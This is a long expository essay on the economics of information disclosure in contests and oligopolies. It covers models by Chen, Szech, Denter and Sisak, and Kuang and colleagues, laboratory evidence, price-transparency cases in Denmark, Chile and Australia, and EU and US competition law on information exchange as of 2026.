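Suppose that, on average, development takes five years with the old technology and one year with the new, and discovering the new technology takes two and a half years. Ignoring running costs, a firm that makes the discovery while its rival is still searching wins 86% of the time if it keeps the discovery secret. If it patents, the rival could switch to the old technology and win one time in six, so licensing can bring the discoverer at most 83% of the prize. The firm therefore does slightly better by concealing the discovery,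 but this lengthens the expected race from 21 months with licensing to 25.

Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large and the law also strongly protects prior users, meaning firms that made the same discovery independently before someone else patented it. When protection is weak, patenting is more attractive because a patent can shut out a rival that already has the method. A larger prize encourages firms to enter the race, but beyond some point it also encourages secrecy.

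### Contests in which firms do disclose

The argument for withholding depends on the kind of information and the kind of contest. Szech examines firms that can publish an estimate of their own strength. Each firm decides whether to publish before it receives the estimate, and learns its actual strength only afterwards. If its rival stays silent, a firm does strictly better by publishing.

With the example's valuations, suppose the estimate gives a firm either a 35% or a 65% chance of being strong, with equal probability. If neither firm publishes, each earns 0.25. If only one publishes, it earns 0.289 and its silent rival earns 0.306. The publishing firm gains because a low estimate makes its rival compete less hard, which helps the firm if it turns out to be strong. A high estimate sometimes makes a weak rival drop out, which helps the firm if it turns out to be weak. If both publish, each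 earns 0.289. A firm therefore wants to publish only when its rival stays silent.

Chen's signals differ in that only the recipient sees the result. Szech's finding is thus an exception to the claim that firms disclose nothing, but in this example it does not lead both firms to disclose reliably. Szech notes that a firm's best response to a rival that publishes depends on how the estimates are distributed.

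A larger exception arises when luck affects who wins and one firm is clearly the favourite. In *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, Ewerhart and Lareida (2024) assume that firms have verifiable evidence of their strength and decide whether to disclose it after learning how strong they are. The weakest possible underdog reveals itself so that the favourite will relax, and the strongest possible favourite reveals itself to discourage the underdog. Rivals can then infer that a silent firm is at neither extreme, which gives the firms closest to those extremes a reason to disclose too, and the process continues until everyone has disclosed. When the contest is uneven enough, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome.

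In an earlier version of the work, Ewerhart and Grünseis warned that this result can leave both sides worse off on average than if neither could disclose. The result also depends on rivals being able to verify what is disclosed. According to the University of Zurich's *Top Publication in Game Theory*, which summarises the published study, exchanging unverifiable information can never affect the outcome of such a contest.

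The prediction that rivals will withhold information is therefore strongest when the firms are evenly matched and a small lead decides the contest. It is much weaker when one firm is clearly ahead and the outcome depends a good deal on luck.

### Compulsory disclosure

Chen's remedy is a rule that sets a minimum accuracy for the signal each firm must send. In the example, neither firm would exceed the minimum, since extra accuracy only helps the rival. Any common accuracy between 1/2 and 1 leaves both firms better off than no rule, so the regulator does not need to find the exact best level.

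Enforcement is harder. A firm that breaks a 0.65 rule gains 0.056, about 18% of its expected payoff. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 0.56, more than half of what the prize is worth to a weak firm. The regulator must also be able to measure accuracy, because a firm can add noise in secret.

Forcing firms to disclose information may also be the wrong policy, even if it works. *Where Ignorance is Bliss, 'tis Folly to be Wise* (Denter and Sisak, 2010) studies a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Everyone knows how much winning is worth to the incumbent, but only the newcomer knows whether its own valuation is high or low.

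Competition is fiercest between similar rivals. Disclosure therefore helps a high-valuation newcomer if the incumbent is weak, because the incumbent gets discouraged, but hurts it if the incumbent is strong, because the incumbent fights harder. A low-valuation newcomer has the opposite interests but less to win, so the high-valuation case determines what the newcomer prefers before it learns its valuation. It prefers disclosure if the incumbent's valuation is below the square root of the product of the newcomer's two possible valuations. The incumbent prefers disclosure under the same condition, and disclosure then also reduces effort. Letting the parties decide therefore produces disclosure exactly when it helps both, while a mandate imposes it regardless.

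The differences can be small, however. If the newcomer's valuation is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the dividing line is about 1.41. When the incumbent's valuation is 1.8, compulsory disclosure lowers the newcomer's expected payoff from 0.349 to 0.341 and the incumbent's from 0.577 to 0.574. Total effort rises by less than 1%.

Denter and Sisak also find that as effort counts for more and luck for less, agreement becomes less likely and leaving the decision to the parties is no longer optimal. The all-pay contest, where luck plays no part, is the extreme case. Their argument concerns full disclosure by one side, whereas Chen's minimum requires both sides to disclose a little. A regulator would therefore need to know how much luck affects the outcome, and whether one firm or both have something to hide, before choosing between the two policies.

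Denter and Sisak offer some evidence that firms disclose voluntarily. They cite a count by the campaign group Friends of the Earth Europe, which found that 60% of the 50 largest European companies had chosen to report their lobbying expenditure to the EU register in 2008. But spending is only indirect evidence of what winning was worth to these companies, and they may have reported it to look respectable.

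### Binding agreements

Firms could also bind themselves by contract. Under an all-or-nothing agreement, a firm that refuses to sign receives no information, so it cannot get the lone withholder's 0.3625. It gets 0.306 if it signs and 0.25 if it refuses, so it signs. Firms therefore gain from joining an agreement on partial sharing, but in the benchmark case they would not gain from joining one on full sharing.

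The firms might still disagree about terms. One could insist on receiving a signal of accuracy 0.65 while sending one of only 0.55, which would earn it 0.344 and its rival 0.269. Both would do better than without a deal, so either could hold out for the larger share.

Courts must also be willing to enforce the contract, and competition authorities watch exchanges of information between competitors. Kovenock and colleagues note in the published version of their study that, under European guidelines, the assessment of such exchanges depends on the features of both the market and the exchange, and that the US Supreme Court does not treat them as always harmful. An agreement may therefore be lawful, but firms cannot assume it is.

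Even a valid contract has to specify accuracy in terms a court can apply. An information centre could help by running the exchange for both firms. In *Optimal information exchange in contests*, such a centre already knows both valuations and publishes a signal about them. Real firms would first have to supply that information, and they would have the same reasons to withhold it from the centre as from each other.

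### Repeated contests

Firms that compete repeatedly can punish withholding without a court. Suppose each firm shares at an accuracy of 0.65 until it discovers that the other has stopped, and then never shares again. A firm that withholds gains 0.056 in the current contest and loses 0.056 in every later one. If the other firm discovers this before the next contest, sharing continues as long as each firm values a payoff in the next contest at least half as much as the same payoff now.

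Slow detection makes this condition harder to meet. If a firm needs five contests to detect withholding, the required value of the next contest rises from 0.5 to about 0.87, and with ten contests it rises to about 0.93. Rare contests also make the condition harder to meet. If an equal prize were certain to come up once a decade, the threat would work only if the firms discounted future profits by no more than about 7% a year. The threat would fail if the first winner gained a permanent lead.

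Firms may also be unable to tell for certain whether a rival is withholding information. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models firms that agree to share computer security information, where each firm privately forms an imperfect impression of whether the others are disclosing. If the firms are patient enough and tell each other what they have observed, they can sustain almost full disclosure. The conditions for this result rely on reports from firms other than those under suspicion, and two rivals on their own have no third firm to provide them.

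The way firms exchange information also affects whether they disclose it. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) studies two players who repeatedly trade information when each disclosure leaves the player making it worse off. Its equilibria require gradual disclosure with no fixed end, because each later disclosure compensates the other player for an earlier one. If both players knew which disclosure was the last, the player making it would get nothing in return. Repeated exchange is therefore most likely to sustain disclosure between firms that meet often and expect to keep meeting, and least likely to do so when one contest may decide the future of the industry.

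### Disclosure that depends on the rival's

A firm could instead commit to send a signal only if its rival has made the same commitment. A rival that withholds then gets 0.25 instead of 0.3625, and mutual sharing becomes an equilibrium.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, develop this idea for computer agents that can inspect each other's programs. Each agent can commit to actions, and to revealing private information, conditional on the other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton give sufficient conditions for these agents to reach outcomes that are efficient given all their private information, without a mediator. They also construct programs that come arbitrarily close to equilibrium behaviour in these games.

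Firms could gain far more from conditional commitments that cover effort as well as information than from exchanging noisy signals. If the two firms in the example spent nothing and gave the prize to whichever valued it more, each would earn 0.875 on average. But an agreement between companies not to compete would usually be illegal collusion, and if they agreed only to exchange signals, each would earn 0.306.

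Each side must see what the other has committed to, which is difficult in practice. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes early versions of programs that read each other's source code as brittle because they cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. Later versions cooperate when they can prove that the other program will too, so they don't need identical code, but they can still be exploited in some ways.

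Inspection carries a further risk in a contest, because a program that decides how hard to compete may contain the firm's valuation or enough information to work it out. If both firms learned everything this way, their expected payoffs would return to 0.25. Conditional disclosure therefore works only if a firm can show its rival the rule it will follow without revealing the information that the rule protects.

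## The case that disclosure can intensify the contest

The gain from partial disclosure depends partly on each firm seeing only its own signal. Suppose instead that a trade newsletter printed both signals, each with accuracy 0.65, so that each firm also saw its rival's signal. This is Szech's case of two firms that both publish an estimate of their strength. Each firm then earns 0.289, compared with 0.306 when the signals are private. The firms earn 0.351 on average when the printed signals differ, but each earns only 0.2275 when they match, which is less than the 0.25 it would earn if the newsletter had printed nothing.

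If both results are "high", each firm has a 65% chance of being strong, and both firms know this. A strong firm earns, on average, the valuation gap of 1 times the 35% chance that its rival is weak. Since a firm is strong 65% of the time, its expected payoff is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The expected payoff is the same if both results are "low".

Chen's 2019 paper treats public signals more generally. An organiser who knows both firms' valuations sends them the same message, chosen from two. The organiser commits beforehand to how often it will send each message when both firms are strong, when both are weak and when they differ. A message can therefore carry information about the pair, for example that the firms are probably evenly matched. Such messages can raise or lower payoffs much more than the newsletter does.

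### Evenly matched or unequal

Let m be the probability that a firm's rival has the same valuation as the firm. In the example, m is 1/2 without any message. Suppose a message changes m equally for strong and weak firms.

At the effort levels that weak firms use, a little extra effort helps only against weak rivals. Its value is proportional to m for a weak firm and to 2(1 − m) for a strong one. At the levels that strong firms use, extra effort helps only against strong rivals, and its value is proportional to 1 − m for a weak firm and to 2m for a strong one. When m lies between 1/3 and 2/3, strong firms gain more from extra effort at both levels, so they always outspend weak ones, as they do without a message. Weak firms spend up to m, so a strong firm that spends exactly m beats every weak rival and earns 2(1 − m) − m, or 2 − 3m.

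If m is above 2/3, the firms are probably evenly matched. A strong firm has little chance of meeting a weak rival, so always staying above the weak firms' range is no longer worthwhile. Strong firms instead randomize their effort between 0 and 2. An effort close to zero almost never wins, and every effort in the range must give the same expected payoff, so a strong firm's expected payoff is zero. Weak firms' expected payoff is also zero.

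If m is below 1/3, the firms are probably unequal, and they spend less. A weak firm never spends more than 1, so a strong firm can win for certain by spending 1. It earns 1, twice what it earns without a message. Weak firms sometimes spend enough to win, but they still earn nothing on average.

Chen shows that the same three outcomes cover any pair of valuations and any odds, although the boundaries between them shift. The equilibrium is also unique under a public signal, but Chen does not establish this for private signals. Profits fall to zero in the same way in Chi and colleagues' contests with strongly correlated valuations. A firm that infers from its own valuation that its rival's is probably similar competes just as hard as one told so by an organiser.

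### How an announcement errs

If the firms interpret the messages correctly, m still averages 1/2 across all pairs, but payoffs depend heavily on which pairs the organiser mislabels. The table gives several announcements for the example, with values calculated from Chen's formulas.

| What both firms hear | Payoff per firm | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Both valuations | 0.25 | 1.125 |
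| "Equal" for all equal pairs and half of unequal pairs | 0.125 | 1.4375 |
| "Unequal" for all unequal pairs and half of equal pairs | 0.375 | 1 |
| Whether both are strong | 0.25 | 1.167 |
| Whether both are weak | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The third row is Chen's example of an announcement that intensifies the contest. Half of all pairs are equal, and all of these hear "equal". Half of the unequal pairs hear it too, so three quarters of all pairs do. Two thirds of the pairs that hear "equal" are equal, so m is exactly 2/3. Weak firms spend between 0 and 2/3, strong firms spend between 2/3 and 2, and neither type earns anything on average. Total effort in these contests averages 5/3, which equals the full average value of the prize to its winner.

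The firms in the remaining quarter of pairs hear "unequal" and know that it is true. Total effort in each of these pairs averages 0.75, and the strong firm earns 2 − 1 = 1. Average total effort over all pairs is 3/4 × 5/3 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 1.4375. A firm earns something only if its pair hears "unequal" (probability 1/4) and it is the strong firm in that pair (probability 1/2), so its expected payoff is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.125.

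Under full disclosure, every unequal pair would know the truth. The false "equal" messages remove half of these easy contests. As the share of unequal pairs that hear "equal" rises from none to all, each firm's payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.125 at the halfway point, then returns to 0.25. Intermediate accuracy, which is best for the firms when signals are private, is worst for them with this announcement.

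In the fourth row, the organiser again mislabels a quarter of all pairs, but this time it tells some equal firms that they are unequal. Among the pairs told "unequal", m is 1/3, and a strong firm earns 1. The expected payoff is 3/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.375.

Chen warns that public disclosure can backfire if an organiser trying to help the firms misjudges how informative its signals are. If an industry association meant its signals to err towards "unequal" but they erred towards "equal", its members would get a third of the intended payoff. Chen notes that private disclosure avoids this risk because private signals of any accuracy reduce total effort.

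The best public signal in the example reveals only whether both firms are weak. If both are weak, they compete for a prize worth 1 and earn nothing. Otherwise, a weak firm knows that its rival is strong and stays out. A strong firm learns nothing about its rival, so it spends between 0 and 1. Its average spending is 0.5, half of what it would be without the message. It beats any weak rival and half of the strong ones, so its expected payoff is 1 after spending. Each firm's overall expected payoff is 0.5, and Chen proves that no public signal does better. Private signals in the example never give a firm more than 0.306.

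Whether society benefits again depends on how much effort is worth to outsiders. Under the welfare formula used earlier, the announcement that doubles payoffs is better than silence if a unit of effort is worth less to outsiders than it costs the firms. The announcement that halves payoffs is better than silence only if a unit of effort is worth at least a third more to outsiders than it costs the firms. That may be true of some research, but it is unlikely where close races lead firms to sacrifice safety.

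### When private signals do better

Chen finds no general ranking of private and public signals. If only one firm in five is strong, each firm earns 0.16 without signals and at most 0.2 with a public signal, but 0.206 with private signals of accuracy 0.7. Chen's text gives the last figure as 0.2297, but the formula in the paper's proof gives 0.206.

Private signals do better here because they let weak firms earn something, which no public signal does. Strong firms earn 1 on average under the best public signal and only 0.85 under private signals. But weak firms earn about 0.046 each under private signals, and four firms in five are weak.

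Private signals also do better than public ones when valuations are very far apart. If winning is worth 100 or 1 with equal probability, a firm earns an average of 24.75 without signals, at most 25 with public signals and about 27.7 with private signals of accuracy 0.7. The best public signal lets strong firms beat weak rivals without spending anything, but this saves little because those rivals would never spend more than 1. Private signals can save much more by making one strong firm underestimate another.

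A public signal that benefits the firms may still give the prize to a firm that values it less. With one strong firm in five, the public signal that is best for the firms sometimes lets a weak firm beat a strong one, but this does not happen with valuations of 100 and 1. *Optimal information exchange in contests* bases a policy on this difference. A regulator who wants allocative efficiency can punish any exchange of information when the firms are similar enough and allow it when they differ enough.

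### When the prize is worth the same to both firms

Full sharing raises effort when values are common. Kovenock and colleagues expect values to be common when the firms' private information is about demand rather than something specific to each firm, such as its costs.

With common values, who wins does not affect efficiency. The firms' total profit and total effort always add up to the value of the prize, so anything that lowers profit raises effort by the same amount. Since full sharing leaves the firms no profit, it raises effort to the full value of the prize.

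In the earlier example, a patent's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, and each firm knows one of them. The patent is worth 1 on average. Total effort is 0.667 if neither firm shares, 0.833 if one does and 1 if both do, so full sharing raises effort by half. If each number were instead one firm's own valuation of the patent, full sharing would lower total effort by a sixth, from 0.333 to 0.278.

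Kovenock and colleagues show that total effort is always highest when both firms share information, but can be lower when only one shares than when neither does. This can happen when good news about one part of the prize makes good news about the other part more valuable, as when a drug needs both a working compound and a large market. A firm that keeps its own information private then gains from learning its rival's.

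Kovenock and colleagues would consider banning sharing under private values, but under common values they would make it compulsory if effort is worth more to outsiders than it costs the firms. A regulator who mistook one case for the other could choose the wrong policy. Many real contests combine the two, since firms may face the same uncertainty about a market but have different costs.

### Organisers who want more effort

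An employer running a promotion contest, or an agency that wants more research on a technology, may want contestants to exert more effort. In *Information Design in Simultaneous All-Pay Auction Contests*, Kuang, Zhao and Zheng (2018) look for the public signal that maximises total effort. In the same example with valuations of 2 and 1, they find the same signal, which labels half of the unequal pairs "equal", and prove that no public signal can raise effort above 1.4375. They also show that an organiser never needs more than two messages and that, for almost any initial beliefs, some public signal produces more effort than disclosing nothing.

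In *Ridge distributions and information design in simultaneous all-pay auction contests*, Kuang, Zhao and Zheng (2024) base their argument on what they call ridge distributions, which are beliefs like those after the "equal" message, where m is exactly 2/3. If m were a little lower, strong firms would keep some profit. If it were a little higher, weak firms would sometimes win and part of the prize's value would be lost. At 2/3, the prize goes to the firm that values it most, and effort equals the prize's full value. Chen proves that an organiser cannot produce ridge distributions with both messages when valuations are independent, so effort in the example always stays below 1.75.

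The organiser must also be able to commit to its disclosure rule. Once it has seen the valuations, it would like to send every pair the message "equal", because pairs that hear "equal" spend more than twice as much as those that hear "unequal". If the firms expected this, they would ignore the message, and total effort would return to 1.25. Kuang and colleagues think that organisers usually keep to their rule to protect their reputation. This is more plausible for an employer who holds promotion contests every year than for an agency that runs a single large competition.

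An organiser has more power when firms do not know their own valuations. In auction theory, a designer who wants the most revenue from two bidders with independent private values should tell them nothing about their own valuations. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) extends this result to the all-pay contest. In the example, when neither firm knows its own or its rival's valuation, both expect the prize to be worth 1.5. They compete as equals, and total effort is 1.5, compared with 1.25 if each had privately learned its own valuation.

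The organiser can do better still with private messages that are slightly positively correlated and never reveal for certain that the two valuations differ. Suppose it privately tells each firm that its valuation is "high" or "low". When the valuations are equal, it tells both firms the truth. When they differ, it tells both the truth with probability 5/7 and otherwise sends both the same message, "high" or "low" with equal probability. The messages agree 64% of the time. A direct calculation shows that the firms earn nothing and total effort rises to about 1.68.

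Chen's private signals lower effort because they inform a firm only about its rival and their errors are independent, so one firm often relaxes or gives up by mistake while the other competes. The messages that raise effort to 1.68 give each firm information about itself, and because they are correlated, each firm expects a well-matched rival. These messages also serve an organiser who wants the firms to exert effort, whereas Chen's main result concerns the firms' payoffs.

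Such designs can fail if the firms talk to each other. Antsygina (2026), in *Optimal information disclosure in contests with communication*, lets contestants exchange truthful messages about what the organiser has told them. They share if and only if their valuations are positively correlated. Sharing often makes the contest uneven and reduces effort, so the organiser prefers to tell them nothing. Without communication, the organiser's best policy when valuations are positively correlated would be private disclosure.

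The best design also depends on the type of contest. *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types* (Serena, 2021) studies contests in which luck matters and a contestant's chance of winning depends on its share of total effort. It finds that an organiser should reveal the contestants' strength when both are strong and conceal it otherwise, whatever the odds that a contestant is strong. In the all-pay example, the same rule lowers total effort from 1.25 to 1.167.

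The effect of disclosure also depends on the number of rivals. Chen and colleagues find that when valuations are strongly correlated, full disclosure lowers effort with two bidders but tends to raise it with many. In *Optimal disclosure in all-pay auctions with interdependent valuations*, Chen and Chen (2024) find that the organiser should disclose almost everything if only one bidder has private information and valuations are interdependent. An organiser who applied a rule from one of these settings to another could easily get less effort than by disclosing nothing.

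### Contests in the laboratory

All of these results assume that firms calculate their best strategies correctly. In a preliminary draft, *Tu mihi soli places*, Rentschler and Turocy (2017) tested part of the theory with 200 participants at a university in Guatemala. Participants competed in fixed pairs for 40 rounds, with 20 pairs in each of five versions of the contest. In every round, each participant privately saw a value of 15 or 30 quetzales and then chose how much to spend. Ten randomly chosen rounds counted for payment.

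The computer drew a hidden number, 15 or 30, with equal probability. Each participant then saw a value that matched the hidden number with a probability that varied between versions. In the private-value versions, the prize was worth that value to the participant. In the common-value versions, it was worth the hidden number, so the value was only a signal. With private values and a match probability of 0.5, the contest was the example used here with every amount multiplied by 15.

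| Prize | Probability of a match | Predicted total spending | Observed total spending (median pair) | Higher value wins, predicted | Higher value wins, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.5 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 100% | 91% |
| Private | 0.6 | 19.5 | 26.7 | 100% | 86% |
| Private | 0.9 | 23.4 | 32.3 | 84% | 80% |
| Common | 0.6 | 21.9 | 26.8 | 100% | 71% |
| Common | 0.9 | 22.5 | 30.4 | 79% | 79% |

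Participants spent too much in every version, but with private values they responded to the competition roughly as the theory predicts. With a match probability of 0.9, two participants had the same value 82% of the time, well above the two-thirds level at which profits should vanish. Total spending was highest in this version, and the participant with the lower value won more often than in the other private-value versions.

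Earnings also moved in the predicted direction. In theory, a participant with the high value earns 7.5 per round when values are independent and nothing when they are strongly correlated. In the median pair, such participants earned 2.06 when values were independent and lost 4.60 when they were strongly correlated. The drop is close to the predicted one, but earnings were lower than predicted in both cases because participants overspent. Telling real rivals that they are evenly matched may therefore cause losses when in theory they would break even.

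With common values and a match probability of 0.6, behaviour was quite different from the prediction. Participants who saw 30 should have spent 11.7 more on average than those who saw 15, but the median pair had a gap of only 4.5, and no pair reached 11.7. Most of the error came from participants who saw 15, who spent about 11 on average, more than twice the predicted amount. The participant with the higher signal should always have won, but won only 71% of the time. This rose to 79% when signals were more accurate, whereas the theory predicts a fall.

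Practice helped less in this version than elsewhere. Between the first and second halves of the session, spending in the median pair with independent private values fell by 1.9 after a low value and 3.0 after a high one, compared with only 0.3 and 0.6 with noisy common values. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* reports a related mistake in another laboratory study, where participants often spent more than the prize's average worth to a winner. They seem to have overlooked what winning would imply about the prize's value, an issue that does not arise when contestants know their own valuations.

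Participants in Rentschler and Turocy's experiment judged how evenly matched they were from their own values and never received an announcement about their rival. The experiment therefore does not test public messages directly, but it supports the mechanism by which they could intensify a contest, at least with private values. Firms would also have to work out what a message implies from the organiser's rule for sending it, which is harder than reading a value off a screen.

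## What customers gain or lose when rivals share information

The contest models represent customers only through the weight placed on the firms' effort. A regulator who adds up everyone's gains and losses may accept private signals because the firms save more than outsiders lose, but a regulator who counts only customers would reject them if customers value the firms' effort at all.

The conflict is greater in ordinary markets, where firms often compete by charging less, because the money a firm gives up in a price cut goes to its customers, while money spent on lobbying may benefit nobody. Since the 1980s, economists have studied what happens when firms in such markets share what they know about demand or costs.

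### A worked duopoly

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and each chooses how much to produce. The market price is A minus their combined output, where A is the level of demand. A is the sum of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 24 or 36. Each firm learns a different one of these numbers, but decides beforehand whether it will report its number truthfully to the other firm.

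If neither firm shares, each produces 23 when its number is high and 17 when it is low, and its expected profit is 409. If both share, each produces a third of A and earns 408 on average. If only one shares, it earns 404 and its rival earns 413. A firm therefore earns 5 more by withholding its number, whatever its rival does, because sharing good news about demand leads the rival to produce more, which lowers the price when the market is most valuable.

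In *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Gal-Or (1985) let firms choose how much of their information about demand to reveal, and found that revealing nothing is the only equilibrium. A reciprocal agreement to share would not help the firms either. Kirby (1988) reports that several studies of firms competing in quantities found that the firms were never strictly better off sharing all their information than sharing none.

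Now suppose that A is fixed at 70 and each firm's cost per unit is either 4 or 16, known only to that firm. A firm that reveals a low cost makes its rival cut output, which raises the price when the firm has most to sell. Sharing now gains the firm 7, whether or not its rival shares.

The results reverse if firms set prices, because a firm does best to raise its price when its rival does, whereas it does best to produce less when its rival produces more. Suppose the products differ somewhat, and each firm sells A minus its own price plus half its rival's price. When demand is uncertain, A is the sum of two numbers that are each 9 or 21. When costs are uncertain, A is 35 and each firm's cost is again 4 or 16. Without uncertainty, a firm would earn 400 in all four cases.

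| Firms choose | Uncertain | Profit, neither shares | Profit, only this firm shares | Profit, only rival shares | Profit, both share | Customers' surplus, neither shares | Customers' surplus, both share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Demand | 409 | 404 | 413 | 408 | 809 | 816 |
| Quantities | Costs | 409 | 416 | 413 | 420 | 809 | 804 |
| Prices | Demand | 409 | 416 | 425 | 432 | 917 | 864 |
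| Prices | Costs | 409 | 407.8 | 409.6 | 408.5 | 809 | 808.3 |

A firm that sets prices wants its rival to know that demand is strong, because the rival will then charge more. But it wants to hide its own low costs, because a rival that knew about them would charge less.

Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, showed that when the information is about demand and the products are substitutes, withholding it is a dominant strategy for firms that set quantities, and sharing it is dominant for firms that set prices. Both results reverse for complements, which customers use together. Gal-Or (1986) showed that when the information is about costs, firms share it if they set quantities and withhold it if they set prices. These findings looked like a list of special cases until Raith (1996) built a general model that contains nearly all the earlier ones and showed that a few principles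 determine when firms want to share.

### When customers gain

Customers' surplus is the value customers get from a product beyond what they pay. In the example, sharing raises this surplus only when firms choose quantities and demand is uncertain, and firms refuse to share in that case. Sharing lowers it in the two cases where firms share willingly.

Better knowledge of demand helps customers if firms respond to high demand by producing more, but hurts them if firms respond by charging more. Higher prices are why the largest loss in the table is in the third row, where customers lose 53 and the two firms together gain only 46.

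When firms compete on quantity and their costs are uncertain, a regulator's verdict on information sharing depends on whose welfare counts. Sharing moves production to the firm with lower costs, and the two firms together gain 22. But one firm now produces less when the other produces more, so total output varies less. Customers lose 5 because they benefit from buying much more when the product is cheap. Total surplus therefore rises by 17. Ganuza and Jansen (2009) describe the literature's answer to whether such firms should be allowed to share cost information as an apparently unambiguous "no".

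That answer takes what firms know as given. Ganuza and Jansen study how the effect on customers may change when firms choose how much to find out. In the model of Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018), firms learn too little about their own costs and set early prices partly to influence what rivals infer from them. If a trade association collects and circulates the cost information, firms no longer have a reason to signal through prices. They investigate their costs more thoroughly, and both customers and society benefit.

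The effect on customers also depends on the kind of data shared. Spector (2020), in *Market share transparency, signaling and welfare*, finds that publishing market shares hurts customers when firms with differentiated products compete on price. When firms compete in quantities, publishing them raises total surplus, but customers may gain or lose.

### Catching a rival that cuts its price

All these models assume that firms still compete after they share information, but shared data can also help them avoid competing. If two firms keep prices high without a binding agreement, each is tempted to undercut the other secretly, but the prospect of being caught restrains it.

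Suppose each firm earns 1 a month while prices are high. A firm that undercuts its rival takes all the customers and earns almost 2 a month, until the rival notices and starts a six-month price war in which neither earns anything. High prices then return. If the rival takes nine months to notice (the detection lag), undercutting gains the firm about 9 and costs it 6, so high prices will not last. If shared data cut the lag to three months, undercutting gains about 3 and still costs 6, so the firms can keep prices high without ever discussing them.

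Data that customers can see also has the opposite effect of making undercutting more tempting, because a price cut attracts more buyers if more of them hear about it. Two governments published prices to help buyers, and the results showed which effect was stronger.

In Denmark, sellers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging more than a quarter of the list price. In October 1993 the competition authority decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish them by firm. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices for the grades of concrete covered rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%.

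The timing of price increases around Aarhus, Denmark's second city, suggests that the publication caused them. The first figures came out in April 1994, and the lowest prices of the four plants studied there rose by 20–25% between April and July. Prices had differed from the local average by up to 30%, but by the end of the period the largest discounts had disappeared and prices were within about 2–4% of the average.

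The building recovery that had begun is unlikely to explain the price increase, because concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, plants had ample spare capacity, and cement had become cheaper. The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group and no prices from before 1994, to which the authority refused access. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996.

Albaek and colleagues also explain why the industry's own trade association could not easily have provided this service. A firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them, so members' reports would not be credible without costly checks. By collecting invoices, the authority unintentionally did this checking for the firms.

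Chile provides stronger evidence because its government introduced disclosure in stages, starting with the capital region in March 2012 and reaching the rest of the country by July. Petrol stations had to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used data from six cities between 2010 and 2013 to compare stations already on the website with those not yet on it. Disclosure raised margins by about 9% on average.

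The effect on margins ranged from an increase of about 12% in the poorest areas to a fall of about 4% in the richest. Records from a smartphone app suggest that the difference came from how much customers searched, as margins rose where few people looked up prices and fell where many did. Luco estimates that the average station earned an extra $27,000 in 2013.

The regions joined in only four groups, each at a different time, which limits the statistical precision, and people may search more where they expect prices to vary. Still, the estimate stayed between 8% and 11% whichever city Luco left out. Publishing prices worked as intended on Italian motorways, where a study Luco cites found that signs showing nearby stations' prices reduced margins by 20%. Those signs were hard to miss, whereas Chilean drivers had to look prices up.

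Customers can also lose when only some firms leave an exchange. Australia's five largest petrol retailers used a platform that showed them one another's prices every 15 or 30 minutes but was closed to customers. After the competition authority sued, one retailer left under a settlement, but the platform kept collecting its prices for the other four. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that margins then rose by roughly half.

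The retailer that left could no longer respond quickly to price cuts, so it changed its prices less often. This in effect committed it to higher prices, which let its rivals raise theirs while still undercutting it. Its market share fell by a third, but its profits rose by 4% and its rivals' by 38–77%. As in Chen's contest, one-sided information can be beneficial, but here both sides gained because drivers paid more.

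### The law in late 2026

The European Union bans agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission explains when exchanging information falls under this ban. Some exchanges are illegal even without proof that they affected the market. These have included exchanges of current prices and pricing plans, production capacity, commercial strategy, demand forecasts and future product features that matter to consumers.

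In other cases, the Commission looks at the data and the market. Data that identifies individual firms is more suspect than an industry total, because rivals can use it to see which firm cut its price and punish it. Recent data is more suspect than old data. In past cases the Commission treated figures more than a year old as historical, but an EU court found in 2019 that past auction results were still highly relevant to competitors. The risk of collusion is greatest in markets with few firms, similar products and high barriers to entry.

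Under the guidelines, a single firm's disclosure can be enough to break the law, because the Commission presumes that a competitor will use sensitive information it receives unless it publicly objects or reports the disclosure. Sharing false or misleading information can also break the law, since it may still influence what a competitor does.

Publishing information does not always make sharing it lawful. The Commission accepts price boards at petrol stations because drivers use them, but it is wary of announcements about future prices, which inform competitors more than customers. Firms may also defend an exchange by showing that customers share in its benefits.

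In the United States, exchanging information is not automatically illegal, and courts weigh its harms against its benefits. Firms now have less official guidance on what is allowed. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the antitrust agencies had already withdrawn health care policy statements that protected some information sharing when, in December 2024, they also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors.

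The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the public in early 2026 what new guidance should cover, with information and data sharing among the possible topics. The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair has since questioned the sincerity of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits to development.

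Recent American cases give a better idea of what enforcers object to. Agri Stats, a data company, collected prices, output and costs from meat processors and sold them detailed reports that restaurants and grocers could not buy. The government alleged that this helped the processors raise prices. In May 2026 the Justice Department proposed a settlement without any admission of wrongdoing. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* (2026) sets out the terms, which still needed a court's approval:

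- Sales data must be aggregated and must not identify the companies that supplied it.
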